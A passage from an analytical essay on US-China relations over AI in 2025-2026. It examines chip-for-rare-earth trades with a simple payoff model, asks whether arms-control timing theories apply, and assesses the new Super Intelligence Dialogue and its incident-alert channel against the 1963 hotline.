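| H200 licenses, December 2025 | Sales to approved buyers | 25% of the proceeds | None, only a cap on imports |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Warnings of serious incidents | The same from the other side | None |

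Each government lifted a control that it had imposed on the other, so none of these moves was a bargain for restraint. The earlier worked example, in which withholding chips was worth 0.09 to the observing state, helps to explain why. Suppose the rival can also withhold magnets, which would reduce the observing state's payoff by 0.12 and its own by 0.03. The observing state then does better to release the chips and lose 0.09 than to go without magnets and lose 0.12. The rival gains 0.09, resumes its magnet sales, and runs its program at full strength.

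With the same numbers, the observing state would restore its chip controls once it found enough magnets elsewhere to bring the cost below 0.09. Each side therefore has reason to secure its own supply while the trade lasts. China has done so by protecting Huawei, and the United States by financing mines and magnet factories. Such a trade is likely to be temporary, and it does not require either side to trust the other's intentions about AI.

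The example fits July 2025 best, when officials openly linked chips to magnets. It fits the H200 decision less well, since nobody announced a Chinese concession. But the truce was then only six weeks old, and Reuters reported that some in Washington still argued for leniency because they feared new restrictions would provoke another mineral ban. Months of lobbying preceded the decision, and Trump may have made it mainly because Huang asked him to. If so, a company's interest prevailed over the government's worry about a rival.

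Both sides delivered less than they had agreed to. Beijing kept most H200s out, and a year after Busan, Chinese rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the 2025 trade war, according to HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026).

Bas and Coe predict that deals to limit a program come early or late in its development, with a gap in the middle. The chip trades can't test that prediction because none of them limited a program. Their timing followed the magnet shortage and the expiry dates of successive tariff truces. The absence of a deal on limits fits the gap, though. By 2025 Chinese companies had come too close to the best American models for chip controls to stop them, and nobody expected Washington to go to war over a data center.

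The absence has simpler explanations, however. AI earns money, and neither government had shown much interest in limiting its own companies. No one knows, either, whether 2026 is the middle of this program or close to its end. A limit on training or computing power signed when neither side was threatening anything worse than tariffs would count against Bas and Coe, while one that followed a believable threat to attack data centers would support them.

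### The dialogue on superintelligence

The United States and China also discussed the risks of AI. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but their agreement did not cover AI development. The Trump administration took up the subject in September 2026, when negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations just before Xi's visit to Washington, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

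At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents and to hold regular talks on the technology's risks and benefits. The White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted the United States to stay ahead.

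Bessent described the plan in most detail on 10 November. He expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control, and he wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He also said the two governments should have no illusions about their differences.

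| Subject | What the two governments agreed |
|---|---|
| Serious incidents | To set up a direct channel for alerts |
| Testing before release | An exchange of methods, which Bessent expected |
| Size of data centers or training runs | Nothing |
| Release of dangerous models | Nothing |
| Inspection of each other's laboratories | Nothing |
| Export controls on chips and minerals | Nothing |

An alert channel resembles the teletype hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their messages traveled. The hotline reduced the danger of accidental war but removed no warheads, and the first treaty to limit the two countries' long-range missiles came nine years later. The AI channel could likewise keep one government from mistaking an accident in the other's laboratory for an attack. It adds little to what Debs and Monteiro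 call detection, because a government would learn of a dangerous system only after something had gone wrong and the other side had chosen to report it.

Sharing test methods might eventually matter more, because two governments that want to limit a kind of model must first agree on how to recognize one, and common tests would help them do that. But they could also share methods for years without agreeing on any limit.

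When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). That would be a step beyond September, but the report does not describe the guardrails, and it quotes Trump as saying that he and Xi did not discuss how to define superintelligence. Chinese officials left chip controls, rare earths and the truce out of their summary of the meeting and announced only an action plan for "strategic stability." The agreement on guardrails needs confirmation from one of the governments.

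The new American rule on remote access to chips took effect on the day they met. China's Foreign Ministry had already called it "typical economic coercion," according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures because the rule departed from what the two leaders had agreed, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). On this Chinese reading, the truce does contain a promise about AI, that Washington will not add to its controls. Such a promise would limit American efforts to deny China chips without limiting China's AI program.

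Beijing still held back, and on 24 November it extended its pause on the gallium, germanium and antimony ban, three days before the pause was due to end. It could have punished Washington without any new announcement by letting the pause lapse. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told Bloomberg that China was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce but retained "a re-escalation switch." Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thought Beijing had probably planned the extension before Huang's return to Nvidia and announced it early to encourage Trump.

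Tensions soon rose again. On 30 November China imposed export controls on certain advanced robots and their components. Hours later, three American departments warned companies about the risks of doing business in China. Days earlier, Washington had announced a new 20% tariff on Chinese goods, a level that Beijing had already accepted, and warned that the tariff could double if talks collapsed, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*.

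The truce expires on 10 January 2027, a week after Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Three bills before Congress would let it block exports of advanced chips, make companies track the chips they sell, and press American allies to restrict chipmaking equipment. Paul Triolo, a technology policy adviser at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told Reuters that Beijing would treat all three as major breaches of the truce and retaliate strongly. The AI dialogue has no separate text to protect it if that happened. Trump and Xi were due to discuss the relationship again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.
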